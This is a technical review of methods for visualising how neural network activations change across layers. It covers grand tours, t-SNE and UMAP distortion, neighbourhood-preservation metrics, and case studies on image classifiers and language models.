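Asimov warned that viewers would need a lot of experience to interpret these animations, and thought that even four dimensions were a major challenge. The evidence since then consists largely of demonstrations. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger show what an expert found in particular datasets, as do Gamage and colleagues and *dtour*. None of them measures how often ordinary users find a pattern that is there, or report one that isn't. The claim that tours make high-dimensional structure easier to understand is therefore plausible but poorly tested.

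Viewers can use artificial data to test whether they would notice clusters. A researcher can generate two datasets with as many points and dimensions as the real embedding, one a single round cloud and the other a few clusters of known size and spacing. If the viewer can't tell these apart in a few minutes of touring, failing to see clusters in the real embedding is only weak evidence that there are none. Lee and colleagues mention *geozoo*, an R package that generates many high-dimensional shapes for this kind of practice.

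### Current software

Most tour software is written for the statistical language R, but recent tools also run in a web browser.

| Software | Main use |
|---|---|
| *dtour* | Grand, guided and manual tours in a browser or a Python notebook |
| *tourr* | The widest choice of tour types in R, including slices and the sage display |
| *detourr* | Interactive tours in two or three dimensions, with selections linked to other plots |
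| *langevitour* | Animated tours, which Gamage and colleagues used to display their nets |
| *quollr* | Fitting those nets and calculating their error |
| *liminal* | A tour beside a t-SNE or UMAP plot |

*pandemonium* (2026) describes an R program that uses *detourr* for its tours. Guided tours can take a long time to calculate, so the program computes the whole path in advance and lets the user jump straight to the final view.

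*dtour* suits large probe sets best. On a 2021 laptop with an Apple M1 Max chip, it drew up to 5 million points at about 60 frames per second and 20 million at 25. It accepts any sequence of projections and can also move through a series of two-dimensional embeddings with matching rows, such as one embedding for each layer of a network. When it moves between two embeddings, it visibly marks the frames in between.

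## What the projection loses and how to measure it

A tour adds no distortion to a 15-dimensional embedding, but the embedding may already misrepresent the layer. Each of the four steps between the activations and the plot can lose information: pooling, embedding, choosing a two-dimensional view, and drawing. An error in one step carries over into the next, and readers can't tell from the finished plot which step introduced it.

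### Pooling, embedding, view and overplotting

Pooling can make different patterns identical. Suppose that in four neighbouring grid positions, a channel has the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 for one photograph and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for another. The Euclidean distance between these two sets of values is 3.46, but averaging reduces both to a single 1. A measurement that starts from the pooled activations misses this loss. To include it, a researcher must find each input's neighbours in the unpooled activations, which is practical for a subset of the inputs. Even at 163,072 values per image, 1,000 images take up only about 0.65 GB.

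The embedding usually loses the most information, and no method can avoid losing some. In a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, counting ties. The limit is 12 in three dimensions, 24 in four and 240 in eight. If one very typical photograph is the nearest neighbour of 100 others in some layer, a flat picture can keep at most six of those relations. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove more generally, in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, that any method with a fixed number of output dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets. Real activations have far more structure than an arbitrary dataset, so a researcher can't tell from the theorem how much an embedding of a particular layer loses.

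A single flat view of the embedding then hides much of the distance between points, but the tour can reveal it in other views.

Overplotting happens when dots cover one another. With a radius of 3 pixels, 50,000 dots have a total area of 1.4 million pixels, but a 1,000 by 1,000 plot has only 1 million. If the software draws one class after another, the last class looks larger than it is, and a rare class drawn early can be hidden. Drawing small, half-transparent dots in random order reduces the problem. Zooming in separates crowded points unless they have the same coordinates.

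### Eight points on a circle

A small example shows why flattening forces a choice between errors. Eight points lie on a circle of radius 1, with the first at 10° and the others every 45° after it. Each point has two nearest neighbours, one on either side, so there are 16 neighbour relations. The task is to show the points on a line.

One solution is to cut the circle between points 8 and 1 and straighten it into a line. Points 2 to 7 keep both neighbours. Point 1 keeps point 2, but point 8 is now at the far end, so point 3 takes its place. Similarly, point 8 keeps point 7 but loses point 1 and gains point 6. The line keeps 14 of the 16 neighbour relations.

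The other solution is to leave the circle whole and look at its shadow on the horizontal axis:

| Point | Angle | Position of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 0.98 |
| 2 | 55° | 0.57 |
| 3 | 100° | −0.17 |
| 4 | 145° | −0.82 |
| 5 | 190° | −0.98 |
| 6 | 235° | −0.57 |
| 7 | 280° | 0.17 |
| 8 | 325° | 0.82 |

Points 3 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, 2 units apart, but their shadows are only 0.35 apart. Points 1 and 5 keep both of their neighbours, points 4 and 8 keep one each, and the rest keep none. The shadow therefore keeps 6 of the 16 neighbour relations.

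However, a viewer can correct the shadow's errors by turning the circle. After a quarter turn, the shadows of points 3 and 7 are 1.97 apart, and the views from before and after the turn together give the exact position of every point on the circle. Turning the straightened line doesn't correct its error, because points 8 and 1 stay at opposite ends.

Points 3 and 7 are *false neighbours* in the shadow because they are close in the picture but not in the data. Points 8 and 1 are *missing neighbours* in the straightened line because they are close in the data but not in the picture. PCA behaves like the shadow and mainly produces false neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP can produce missing neighbours by cutting the data open, as the straightened line does. They also produce false neighbours when a layer doesn't fit in the plane.

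### Neighbour recall, trustworthiness and continuity

*Neighbour recall* is the share of true neighbours that the picture keeps. Let A_i be the k nearest neighbours of input i in the activations, and P_i its k nearest neighbours in the picture. For n inputs,

recall(k) = (1 / nk) Σ_i |A_i ∩ P_i|

where |A_i ∩ P_i| is the number of inputs in both sets. The straightened line has a recall of 14/16, or 0.88, and the shadow has 6/16, or 0.38.

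Both sets have k members, so the number of missing neighbours equals the number of false ones. Recall therefore gives the number of errors but not their size. With k = 15, a neighbour that moves from 15th to 16th place lowers recall as much as one that moves to the far side of the picture.

*Trustworthiness*, which Venna and Kaski introduced in 2001, takes the size of the false neighbours' errors into account:

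T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (r_i(j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours of input i, the members of P_i that are not in A_i. The rank r_i(j) is input j's place when all inputs other than i are sorted by their distance from i in the activations. A false neighbour ranked 16th adds a small penalty, while one ranked 1,000th adds a large one.

*Continuity* does the same for missing neighbours:

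C(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (s_i(j) − k)

Here the inner sum runs over the members of A_i that are not in P_i, and s_i(j) is the rank of j in the picture. Both formulas require k to be less than half of n and equal 1 when the k nearest neighbours are all correct.

For the circle, with k = 2 and tied points sharing their average rank, the scores are:

| Picture | Recall | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
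|---|---|---|---|
| Straightened line | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Shadow | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The line has high trustworthiness because its two false neighbours are only slightly too far away in the data. Its continuity is lower because points 8 and 1 have dropped to last place in each other's ranking. The shadow has very low trustworthiness because many false neighbours come from the other side of the circle. Its missing neighbours have slipped by only one or two places each, so each one lowers continuity only slightly.

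These scores need to be compared with those of a random placement. For 2,000 inputs and k = 15, random placement gives a recall of about 0.008 but a trustworthiness and continuity of about 0.5, so a trustworthiness of 0.6 is poor. Trustworthiness can be high even when every neighbour shown is wrong. If all 15 neighbours of every input are false, but each is really in about 150th place, recall is 0 and trustworthiness is still 0.93. Such a picture shows only the broad regions of the layer. Reporting recall alongside trustworthiness, at a small k such as 15 and a larger one such as 150, reveals this problem.

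All three scores use only the order of the neighbours. If a picture doubles the gap between two clusters without changing any point's nearest neighbours, the scores stay the same.

### Neighbourhood hit measures class separation

*Neighbourhood hit* is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the picture that have the same class label as that point, averaged over all points. It uses only positions in the picture and class labels, so it can't measure how well the picture represents the activations. Rauber and colleagues, who used it with k = 6, nevertheless described it as a measure of projection quality.

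For example, a projection could place each of 2,000 images, split equally into ten classes, at a random position inside a disc for its class. If the discs are far apart, the neighbourhood hit is 100%, but the neighbour recall is at most about 3%. Conversely, an accurate projection of an early layer that mixes the classes should have a low neighbourhood hit.

A researcher can make the score more informative by calculating it twice, once with neighbours from the picture and once with neighbours from the activations. If 60% of neighbours in the activations share a label but 80% of neighbours in the picture do, the projection has exaggerated the separation.

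### When layers lose different amounts

Comparisons between layers can also mislead, because a projection that distorts one layer more than another can make their pictures differ even where the network has changed nothing.

Distortion depends partly on a layer's *intrinsic dimension*, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small movement within the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. Li and Scheidegger note that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as the data's intrinsic dimension, which is hard to estimate in practice. Even that many may not be enough. A circle needs two dimensions, because a one-dimensional picture has to cut or fold it.

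Suppose the inputs in one layer vary equally in two directions, and those in the next layer vary equally in ten. Two photographs are 6 units apart in both layers, and the difference between them is spread evenly over those directions. A two-dimensional PCA plot of the first layer shows the full distance. A plot of the second layer keeps only two of the ten directions, so it shows a distance of 6 × √0.2, or about 2.7. A viewer who compares the plots would conclude that the network now represents the photographs as more alike, although they are still 6 units apart.

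Nonlinear methods have the same problem, but it is harder to predict. Li and Scheidegger gave every layer of GoogLeNet 15 UMAP dimensions, although their loss curves showed that some layers needed more than others. It is safer to give every layer as many dimensions as the most demanding one needs. Where that isn't possible, researchers need stronger evidence before attributing a visible change in a lower-fidelity layer to the network.

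Even when two layers have the same recall, say 0.4, their projections can lose different neighbours, so a group may be shown accurately in one picture and scattered in the other.

### Checks before reading a change as real

Each layer's picture should come with its own recall, trustworthiness and continuity scores. The scores for a group of interest matter more than the average, which a small group hardly affects. Rauber and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of the whole picture and of its parts, and discarding any part that scores badly. A picture can keep every neighbour and still exaggerate the gaps, so their claim that patterns in a high-quality part are present in the data is too optimistic if the score depends only on ranks.

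Repeating the fit shows which features of the layout depend on chance. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) notes that t-SNE and UMAP results depend on the optimisation algorithm, the starting positions and the settings. Rauber and colleagues warn that an outlier may appear from one start and not from another. A reasonable minimum is five random seeds and three neighbour counts or perplexities per layer. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* describes a spectrum of layouts that includes both methods, and recommends looking at several to avoid over-interpreting one. Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a feature, because runs that all start from the same PCA layout may share its errors.

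Running the same probe set through an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, gives a baseline that reflects only the architecture and the images. Only the difference from this baseline is evidence of training. The baseline can be high; Rauber and colleagues' untrained digit classifier already had a neighbourhood hit of 83.78%.

Artificial data show what the projection produces without real structure. Gamage and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods often exaggerate random patterns. Three controls answer different questions:

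- Shuffling the class labels gives the neighbourhood hit to expect by chance, which is about 10% for ten equal classes.
- Shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately keeps every neuron's range of values but breaks the links between neurons. Clusters that survive this probably don't come from neurons working together.
- Drawing random points from a normal distribution with the layer's own means and covariances keeps the linear links as well. If the result has clusters like those in the real picture, the picture is weak evidence for separate groups.

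Every finding needs confirmation in the original activations. Suppose that night-time photographs appear to join the cluster of cars between layers 8 and 9. The researcher can find each night-time photograph's 15 nearest neighbours in the full activations of both layers and count the cars among them. The researcher should preferably use photographs that were absent from the plot. If they pick out a tight group by eye and then test whether the same points are close together, the test favours the answer that the plot suggested. *On UMAP's true loss function* likewise advises always validating UMAP findings experimentally.

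### Tuning each layer separately: emotions in language models

These choices affect current research on language models. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and recorded every layer's activations, averaged over tokens. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the activations from correctly labelled comments and used its test accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. Each dot in their plots therefore represents an emotion, such as joy or anger, rather than a single comment. There are 20 dots for Gemma-2-9B and 16 for Mistral-7B.

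Choi and Weber's main plots use classical multidimensional scaling, a linear method closely related to PCA. The emotions formed a rough V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions on one arm and unpleasant emotions on the other. Psychologists have described a similar shape in terms of pleasantness and intensity. Choi and Weber then rotated and scaled each layer's plot to fit human ratings of emotion words, and compared the fit with 2,000 random relabellings. The fit was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

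In a supplementary analysis, they replaced this method with UMAP. For every layer, they tried each neighbour count from 3 to 12 and kept the one with the highest trustworthiness. This is a sensible way to get a good picture of a single layer, and much better than choosing the most attractive plot, but it makes layers harder to compare. If one layer gets 3 neighbours and the next gets 12, the first may look more fragmented for that reason alone, because 12 neighbours cover most of the 16 emotions and 3 cover only a few.

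Choosing the best of ten scores also makes the winning score higher than it would be on new data. With so few points, a small change in the distances could select a different neighbour count. In Mistral's early layers, average classifier accuracy was as low as about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The distances there must be largely noise, so high trustworthiness would only mean that the picture reproduces that noise well.

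A single neighbour count for all layers would remove the problem. One way to choose it is to score every layer at each candidate count and take the count whose lowest score is highest. Repeating the analysis at the other counts shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

Choi and Weber's main conclusion doesn't depend on UMAP, because they had already found the V with a linear method. The list of layers that match human ratings varies more with the method. With UMAP, the number of significant layers rose from 36 to 41 for Gemma and fell from 17 to 10 for Mistral. A claim about the layer at which emotional structure first appears would need to hold for both methods.

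### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

These methods have caused sharp debate in biology, where researchers routinely use them to plot the gene activity of single cells. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable tools for exploring such data. They reported high distortion, with frequent errors in both neighbourhoods and clusters, and compared the plots to art. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that this criticism relied on inadequate measures of quality. They accepted that the plots don't preserve distances, but argued that neighbours and classes are preserved well enough for the plots to be useful.

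The two sides were partly measuring different things. In high-dimensional data, distances tend to be nearly equal. If points follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, the standard deviation of the distances between pairs is about 52% of their mean in a plane, but only 2.6% in 768 dimensions. A flat picture can't place thousands of points at nearly equal distances from one another, so any method will do badly if it is judged on how well it preserves distances. The order of the neighbours may still be informative, and de Bodt and colleagues credit the success of t-SNE and UMAP to the methods' focus on that order.

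De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots as a source of hypotheses to test later, and compare them to microscopes. They also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, even though clustering also involves subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more by forcing each input into one group. Their review isn't neutral, however, because Kobak co-wrote both it and the 2024 reply, and McInnes, another co-author of the review, helped create UMAP.

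The comparison with microscopes supports using the plots early in a study, but doesn't help a reader decide whether a particular cluster is real. Mathematical work on t-SNE addresses that question more directly.

### Proofs about clusters in t-SNE

Early results on whether t-SNE preserves clusters were reassuring. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that the early exaggeration phase of t-SNE pulls the members of well-separated clusters together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) pointed out that different clusters could still collapse into each other, and proved that t-SNE keeps sufficiently well-separated clusters apart under broad conditions.

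By these theorems, if the data contain clusters, the picture will show them. A viewer has to reason the other way, from the picture to the data, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that this inference can fail.

Their argument starts from the neighbour probabilities in t-SNE. Suppose that every squared distance between inputs grows by the same amount C. Each term in the formula for p_j|i then becomes

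exp(−(‖x_i − x_j‖² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the layouts that t-SNE can converge to.

For example, suppose squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so inputs in different clusters are three times as far apart as inputs in the same cluster. Adding C = 100 to the squared distances makes them 101 and 109, and the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plot.

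Bergam and colleagues measure the difference with the *silhouette score*. For one input, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

In the example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Such an "impostor" for real data on 2,638 blood cells had much weaker clusters than the original, but its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable. UMAP drew similar clusters for both but put them in different positions.

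The impostor has the same order of neighbours as the original data, so a picture gets the same recall, trustworthiness and continuity when scored against either one. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the picture exaggerates the gaps, but they can from the silhouette score of the activations themselves. It is therefore useful to print that score next to any t-SNE or UMAP plot with striking clusters.

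This property of t-SNE is also useful because independent noise in thousands of neurons adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which t-SNE can ignore. The clusters in an exaggerated picture may therefore correspond to real groups, but the white space between them doesn't show how strongly the layer separates them.

Both methods become unstable when all inputs are nearly the same distance apart. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equally distant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and obtained completely different t-SNE and UMAP pictures. They chose the changes deliberately, so ordinary noise may have a smaller effect. Choi and Weber's emotions may also be nearly equally distant from one another. In Gemma, the average classifier accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer and can't exceed 1, so most emotions were probably at similar distances. For the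 rarest emotions, each pair had only about 40 test comments, so a single extra mistake would change the distance by about 0.025. The match with human ratings shows that the layouts are more than noise, but the position of any one emotion in the UMAP plots is not very reliable.

A single added point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. With a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, two of the original points are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the average. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most others, and the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, but PCA still showed them. Adding one such point affected UMAP less, though adding several could change the shape of its clusters.

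A repeat of the experiment used 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 of these central points could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Averages of activations are a natural addition to a plot, for example to mark the centre of each class, but it is safer to fit the projection without them.

t-SNE has the opposite problem with inputs that are far from everything else, because it draws them towards their likely neighbours. Bergam and colleagues proved that, however extreme an outlier is, the gap between it and the other points can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a test with 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. A t-SNE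 plot is therefore a poor way to find inputs with unusually large activations.

### Testing whether nearby inputs stay together

t-SNE and UMAP have no rule for placing a new input, so *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* proposes one, the *LOO-map* (leave-one-out map). It holds all other points fixed and computes where the method would place one input if its activations were slightly different.

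If a tiny change makes the input jump from one cluster to another, the map is discontinuous there. This is more serious in a region full of inputs, where the picture may have split a continuous group, as the straightened line split the circle. In an empty region, the jump is harmless because it affects no real inputs. A researcher can check a suspicious gap for jumps by gradually moving an input's activations towards those of an input on the other side. The intermediate activations may not correspond to any real photograph or sentence, so this tests the projection rather than the network.

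### Which questions researchers ask of these plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis systems and interviewed 12 regular users and eight specialists. They conclude from earlier evaluations that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances between points or between clusters, cluster density, or how well classes separate. Of the reviewed papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection. The researchers attribute the misuse mainly to limited knowledge, and found that published warnings had done little to change it.

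Their count of misuse rests partly on judgement, because many papers didn't state what the plot was for and the reviewers had to infer it. A paper can also use an unsuitable method and still reach a correct conclusion. The problem may be less common in other fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also found that they use the plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, which can lead to spurious interpretations.

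Jeon and colleagues approve of t-SNE for outliers, which conflicts with the fraud experiment, but "outlier" can mean two things. t-SNE can clearly show an input whose label differs from its neighbors' labels, such as a photograph of a 3 among the 5s, but it tends to hide an input that is far from all the others.

Class separation is the more important item on their list for comparing layers, because plots of a classifier's hidden layers are usually meant to show it. A t-SNE or UMAP plot can suggest that two classes separate between layers 5 and 6. To check this, a researcher can train a simple classifier on each layer's activations and compare the classifiers' accuracy on held-out inputs.

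## Reading how examples move from layer to layer

Viewers must notice a movement between layers before anyone can test it, and whether they notice it depends partly on the display. Researchers show movement with side-by-side plots, animation, or trails that join each input's positions. All three need aligned embeddings, because otherwise much of the visible movement comes from fitting the projections.

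### Side-by-side plots, animation and trails

Side-by-side plots show each layer separately, with the same colours throughout. The viewer can compare layer 3 with layer 9 for as long as necessary. Finding the same photograph in both plots is tedious, so the software usually highlights a selected group in every plot at once. The plots also become small when there are dozens of layers.

Animation moves the points in a single plot from one layer's positions to the next. Rauber and colleagues rejected it because viewers struggle to track many coloured points over many frames. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used it in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, though they acknowledge that earlier research reached no consensus on whether animation or side-by-side plots work better. They chose animation as a natural fit for the Grand Tour, which already rotates the points continuously and lets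 the user drag them.

The objection to animation applies mainly when a viewer tries to follow every point at once. Nobody can follow 2,000 moving points, but a viewer can probably follow 20 brightly coloured ones if the rest are grey. Animation therefore suits following a group the viewer has already chosen, and side-by-side plots are better for finding such a group.

A trail is a line through one input's positions in successive layers. Trails show all the layers in one still picture, but 2,000 inputs and 12 layers produce 22,000 line segments. Rauber and colleagues reduced the clutter by *bundling*, which pulls similar trails together into shared strands. They coloured each strand by class and used brightness to show the layer. In their picture of MNIST digits passing through a network with four hidden layers, the clusters stayed in place, some became tighter, and only a few stray trails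 ran from one cluster to another. They inferred that the layers after the first mainly refine groups that already exist.

The small number of stray trails supports that interpretation, but the rest of the evidence is weaker, because the shared starting layout makes clusters more likely to stay in place and the sizes of t-SNE clusters are unreliable. Trails were also much harder to interpret when they showed training, which ran for hundreds of epochs and produced large changes in the first epoch.

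Bundling can also suggest connections that don't exist. Suppose the inputs in cluster A move to C and those in B move to D. If bundling merges the two sets of lines halfway, the picture looks the same as if A had moved to D and B to C. For this reason, Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025) replaced the bundles from their earlier tool in *LayerFlow*. *LayerFlow* places the layers' plots in a row and joins them with bands, as in a Sankey diagram, where bands show how much passes from one group to another. Inputs that stay together share a smooth band, so an input that changes cluster stands out. To stop the bands from overlapping, the software moves some clusters up or down, which distorts the distances between them.

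The bands depend on how the software clusters each plot, and it picks the best-scoring clustering rule separately for each layer. A band can therefore split because the rule changed, even if the points hardly moved. Plain trails for a few dozen selected inputs avoid this problem.

### Digits before and after training

Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE to compare networks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. One network was fully connected and the other was convolutional. They calculated the neighbourhood hit for each plot of test images:

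| Images | Network | Activations plotted | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, untrained | Last hidden layer | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, trained | Last hidden layer | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, untrained | Last hidden layer | 20.94% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, trained | First hidden layer | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, trained | Last hidden layer | 67% |
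| SVHN | Convolutional, trained | Last hidden layer | 85.02% |

The clear clusters in the trained MNIST plot come mostly from the data rather than from training. The raw pixels already separate the digits well, and a network with random weights preserves most of that separation.

On SVHN, the untrained network hardly separates the digits, so most of the separation in the trained network must come from training. The increase from 52.78% to 67% between the first and last hidden layers fits the common view that later layers represent classes more clearly. Both layers have 1,000 neurons, and Rauber and colleagues projected them with the same t-SNE settings, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But t-SNE may have exaggerated the separation more in one layer than the other, and only computing the same score on the original activations would show whether it did.

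A low neighbourhood hit is harder to interpret than a high one. For the convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the last hidden layer had a neighbourhood hit of only 53.43%, yet the network classified 78.7% of the images correctly. Its output layer can use directions in the activation space that the projection doesn't show. Rauber and colleagues also say that clear separation implies an easy classification task, but unclear separation doesn't imply a difficult one.

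Single points can also be informative. In the MNIST plot, a 3 that looked much like a 5 landed near the cluster of 5s, and the network misclassified it as a 5. In a plot of SVHN training images, two 7s landed among the 1s although the network had classified them correctly. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the last layer may have overfitted by learning to work around a poor representation of these images, but two points are very little evidence, and the researchers advise caution with such small sets. Looking at the image behind an odd point can still reveal a labeling error. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the plotted SVHN training images, and one of them had the wrong label.

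### House numbers and their backgrounds

The best-tested finding in this literature also comes from SVHN. In the plot of the convolutional network's last hidden layer, each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues selected points in both and looked at the images. One cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds, and the other light digits on dark backgrounds.

They also found the split in the activations of individual neurons. Neuron 460 in the same layer helps to distinguish 3s from other digits. When they coloured the plot by this neuron's output, it was high for 3s on light backgrounds but not for the other cluster of 3s. It was also high for a 5 on a light background that resembled a 3. A t-SNE artefact could not explain this difference in output between the two clusters.

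The distinction between dark and light digits seemed useless for reading house numbers, so they predicted that removing it would help the networks. They blurred each image slightly and applied a Sobel filter, which produces a greyscale map of the image's edges in which an edge looks the same whichever side is darker. They then retrained both networks on the filtered images.

The fully connected network's test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points (1,030 more images classified correctly), and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points (169 more images). The paired clusters also disappeared from the new plots. Rauber and colleagues say the convolutional network gained less partly because convolutional layers can already detect edges.

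The clusters disappeared, which is good evidence that the contrast between digit and background caused the split. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence that the split had been harming the networks, because the filter also removes colour and gradual shading. A researcher could isolate the effect of contrast by inverting the brightness of only the light digits and training again. Testing the convolutional network would also require several training runs with different random starting weights, since the starting weights alone could produce a difference of 0.65 points.

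### Shoes, bags and sandals

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger followed clothing photographs from Fashion-MNIST backwards through a small convolutional network, starting at the softmax layer. There, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed one group, apart from all other clothing. Going back through the aligned layers, they found that the shoes were already separate at layer 5.

Because the views are linear projections, the gap they show at layer 5 must exist in the activations. The researchers also took the view from the end of the network, so they had not searched layer 5 for directions that happened to separate these points. But the result only shows that the separation exists by layer 5. It might exist earlier in directions that this view leaves out, or even in the pixels, since shoes have a very different outline from shirts and trousers. Training a linear classifier to tell shoes from other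 clothing at each layer, starting with the pixels, would show how much the first layers contribute.

Hoyt and Owen examined the same clothing photographs in a much larger network, ResNet50, using t-SNE. Trousers were already well separated at layer 17 of 177. Sandals separated from the other shoes by layer 69, and sneakers and ankle boots separated from each other by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts did not fully separate until near layer 173. Both studies suggest that networks separate broad groups before similar classes. But their layer numbers aren't comparable, and this ResNet50 had already been trained on ImageNet, so its early layers may have been unusually good at separating objects.

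Some groups came together instead. Up to layer 49, photographs of bags formed two distant clusters, one of purses with a handle well above the bag and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters touched by about layer 91 and had apparently merged by layer 163 or 173. The network was trained to recognise bags, not to tell the two kinds apart.

A merger in t-SNE could be an artefact, so Hoyt and Owen also used a linear method. For each class and layer, they:

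1. took the activations of that class only and found their first principal component;
2. projected the held-out test images of the class onto it;
3. drew a histogram of the results.

The histogram for bags had two clear peaks by layer 27. The peaks moved closer together in later layers and nearly touched in the last one, but the images at the two extremes were still obviously different kinds of bag. So the network had weakened the distinction without erasing it, even though the t-SNE plot showed a single cluster.

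For sandals, the middle-layer histograms also had two peaks, with flat sandals at one end and high-heeled ones at the other, although the t-SNE plots had not separated the two types. Trousers showed no such split, so the method doesn't find two types in every class. These findings still rest on judgements about the shape of histograms, whereas a classifier trained at each layer to tell purses from satchels would measure how much of that distinction remains.

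The linear plots also showed movement that was not visible in the accuracy scores. In a CIFAR-10 network, Hoyt and Owen projected trucks onto the principal component of the car images. This component roughly measures how car-like an image is, because the clusters are elongated and point away from a common centre. At layer 30, trucks tended to have positive values, so they were more car-like than the average image, but by layer 46 their values were negative. The two classes were still moving apart after layer 30, although accuracy on test images had almost stopped rising by then.

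### Dogs and fish in GoogLeNet

Li and Scheidegger used their aligned UMAP embeddings to follow the ImageNet validation photographs through GoogLeNet. In the first layer, the photographs were arranged mostly by overall colour. By the middle layer 12-Inception, they had formed groups for dogs facing in different directions, for animal faces and for human faces, even though ImageNet has few labels for people.

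In that layer, pictures of dogs with people and of fish held by people were near the other pictures of people. By the final pooling layer, 17-AdaptiveAvgPool2d, the dogs had moved to the main cluster of dogs. The fish had stayed where they were, and joined the other fish only at the penultimate layer, 19-Linear, according to the paper's text, or after it, according to a figure caption. Li and Scheidegger conclude that GoogLeNet takes the presence of people into account when it classifies other objects.

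The late move of the fish is expected, because the 19-Linear layer computes one score for each of the 1,000 classes, so photographs that the network classifies as the same fish must have something in common there. It is more interesting that the fish moved later than the dogs, but UMAP may have exaggerated that delay. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, and UMAP by default links each photograph to about 15 neighbours. If 30 photographs show one kind of fish in someone's hands, UMAP can link each of them only to others among the 30. The group then has few links to other fish, and UMAP can still place it far from them even if the real distance has halved.

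The explanation in terms of people is also untested. Photographs of people holding fish often share water, boats and outdoor clothing, and the fish is usually held sideways in the middle of the picture. Any of these could keep the group together. Li and Scheidegger did not edit the photographs or the activations to test these possibilities, so the explanation remains a hypothesis about what GoogLeNet responds to.

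### Words in BERT

In a language model, the "same example" can be one word in many sentences. Sevastjanova and colleagues used LayerFlow to follow words in sentences drawn from a collection of about 38,000 through BERT, an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once. A computational linguist explored the plots and described what they saw.

For the word "cell", a PCA plot separated mobile phones from the other meanings along its first component. In layers 2, 4 and 5, the second component separated biological cells from prison cells. In layers 4 and 5, prison cells in the phrase "cell block" moved further away from the rest. This last group suggests that the vectors may reflect the neighbouring words as much as the meaning, since sentences about the same kind of cell tend to use the same words. Sentences that mention prison cells without "block" or other typical phrases would help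 to separate the two explanations. The colours for word meanings came from GlossBERT, a word-sense model built on BERT, so some of the agreement between colours and clusters may be circular.

The word "post" shows how a plot can exaggerate small differences. In the first four layers, its vectors were very similar, but AlignedUMAP still split them into distinct clusters. When the linguist drew lines between points that were nearest neighbours in the activations, many lines ran between clusters. The clusters barely existed in the activations, so following them through the early layers would have been misleading.

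The same check gave a better result for "active". In the middle layers, uses before a noun ("active volcano") formed one cluster, and uses after a verb ("the volcano is still active") formed another. Nearest neighbours in the activations matched these clusters. The result also agrees with earlier findings that BERT's middle layers represent syntax.

### Attention, MLPs and the first token

Ning and colleagues plotted activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa on passages from old books. They took the attention and MLP outputs in the middle blocks separately, before the model adds them to the residual stream. Across many blocks, the attention outputs occupied one region of the plots and the MLP outputs another. Each dot represents one component's output at one position rather than a whole text, so the result describes how the two components differ.

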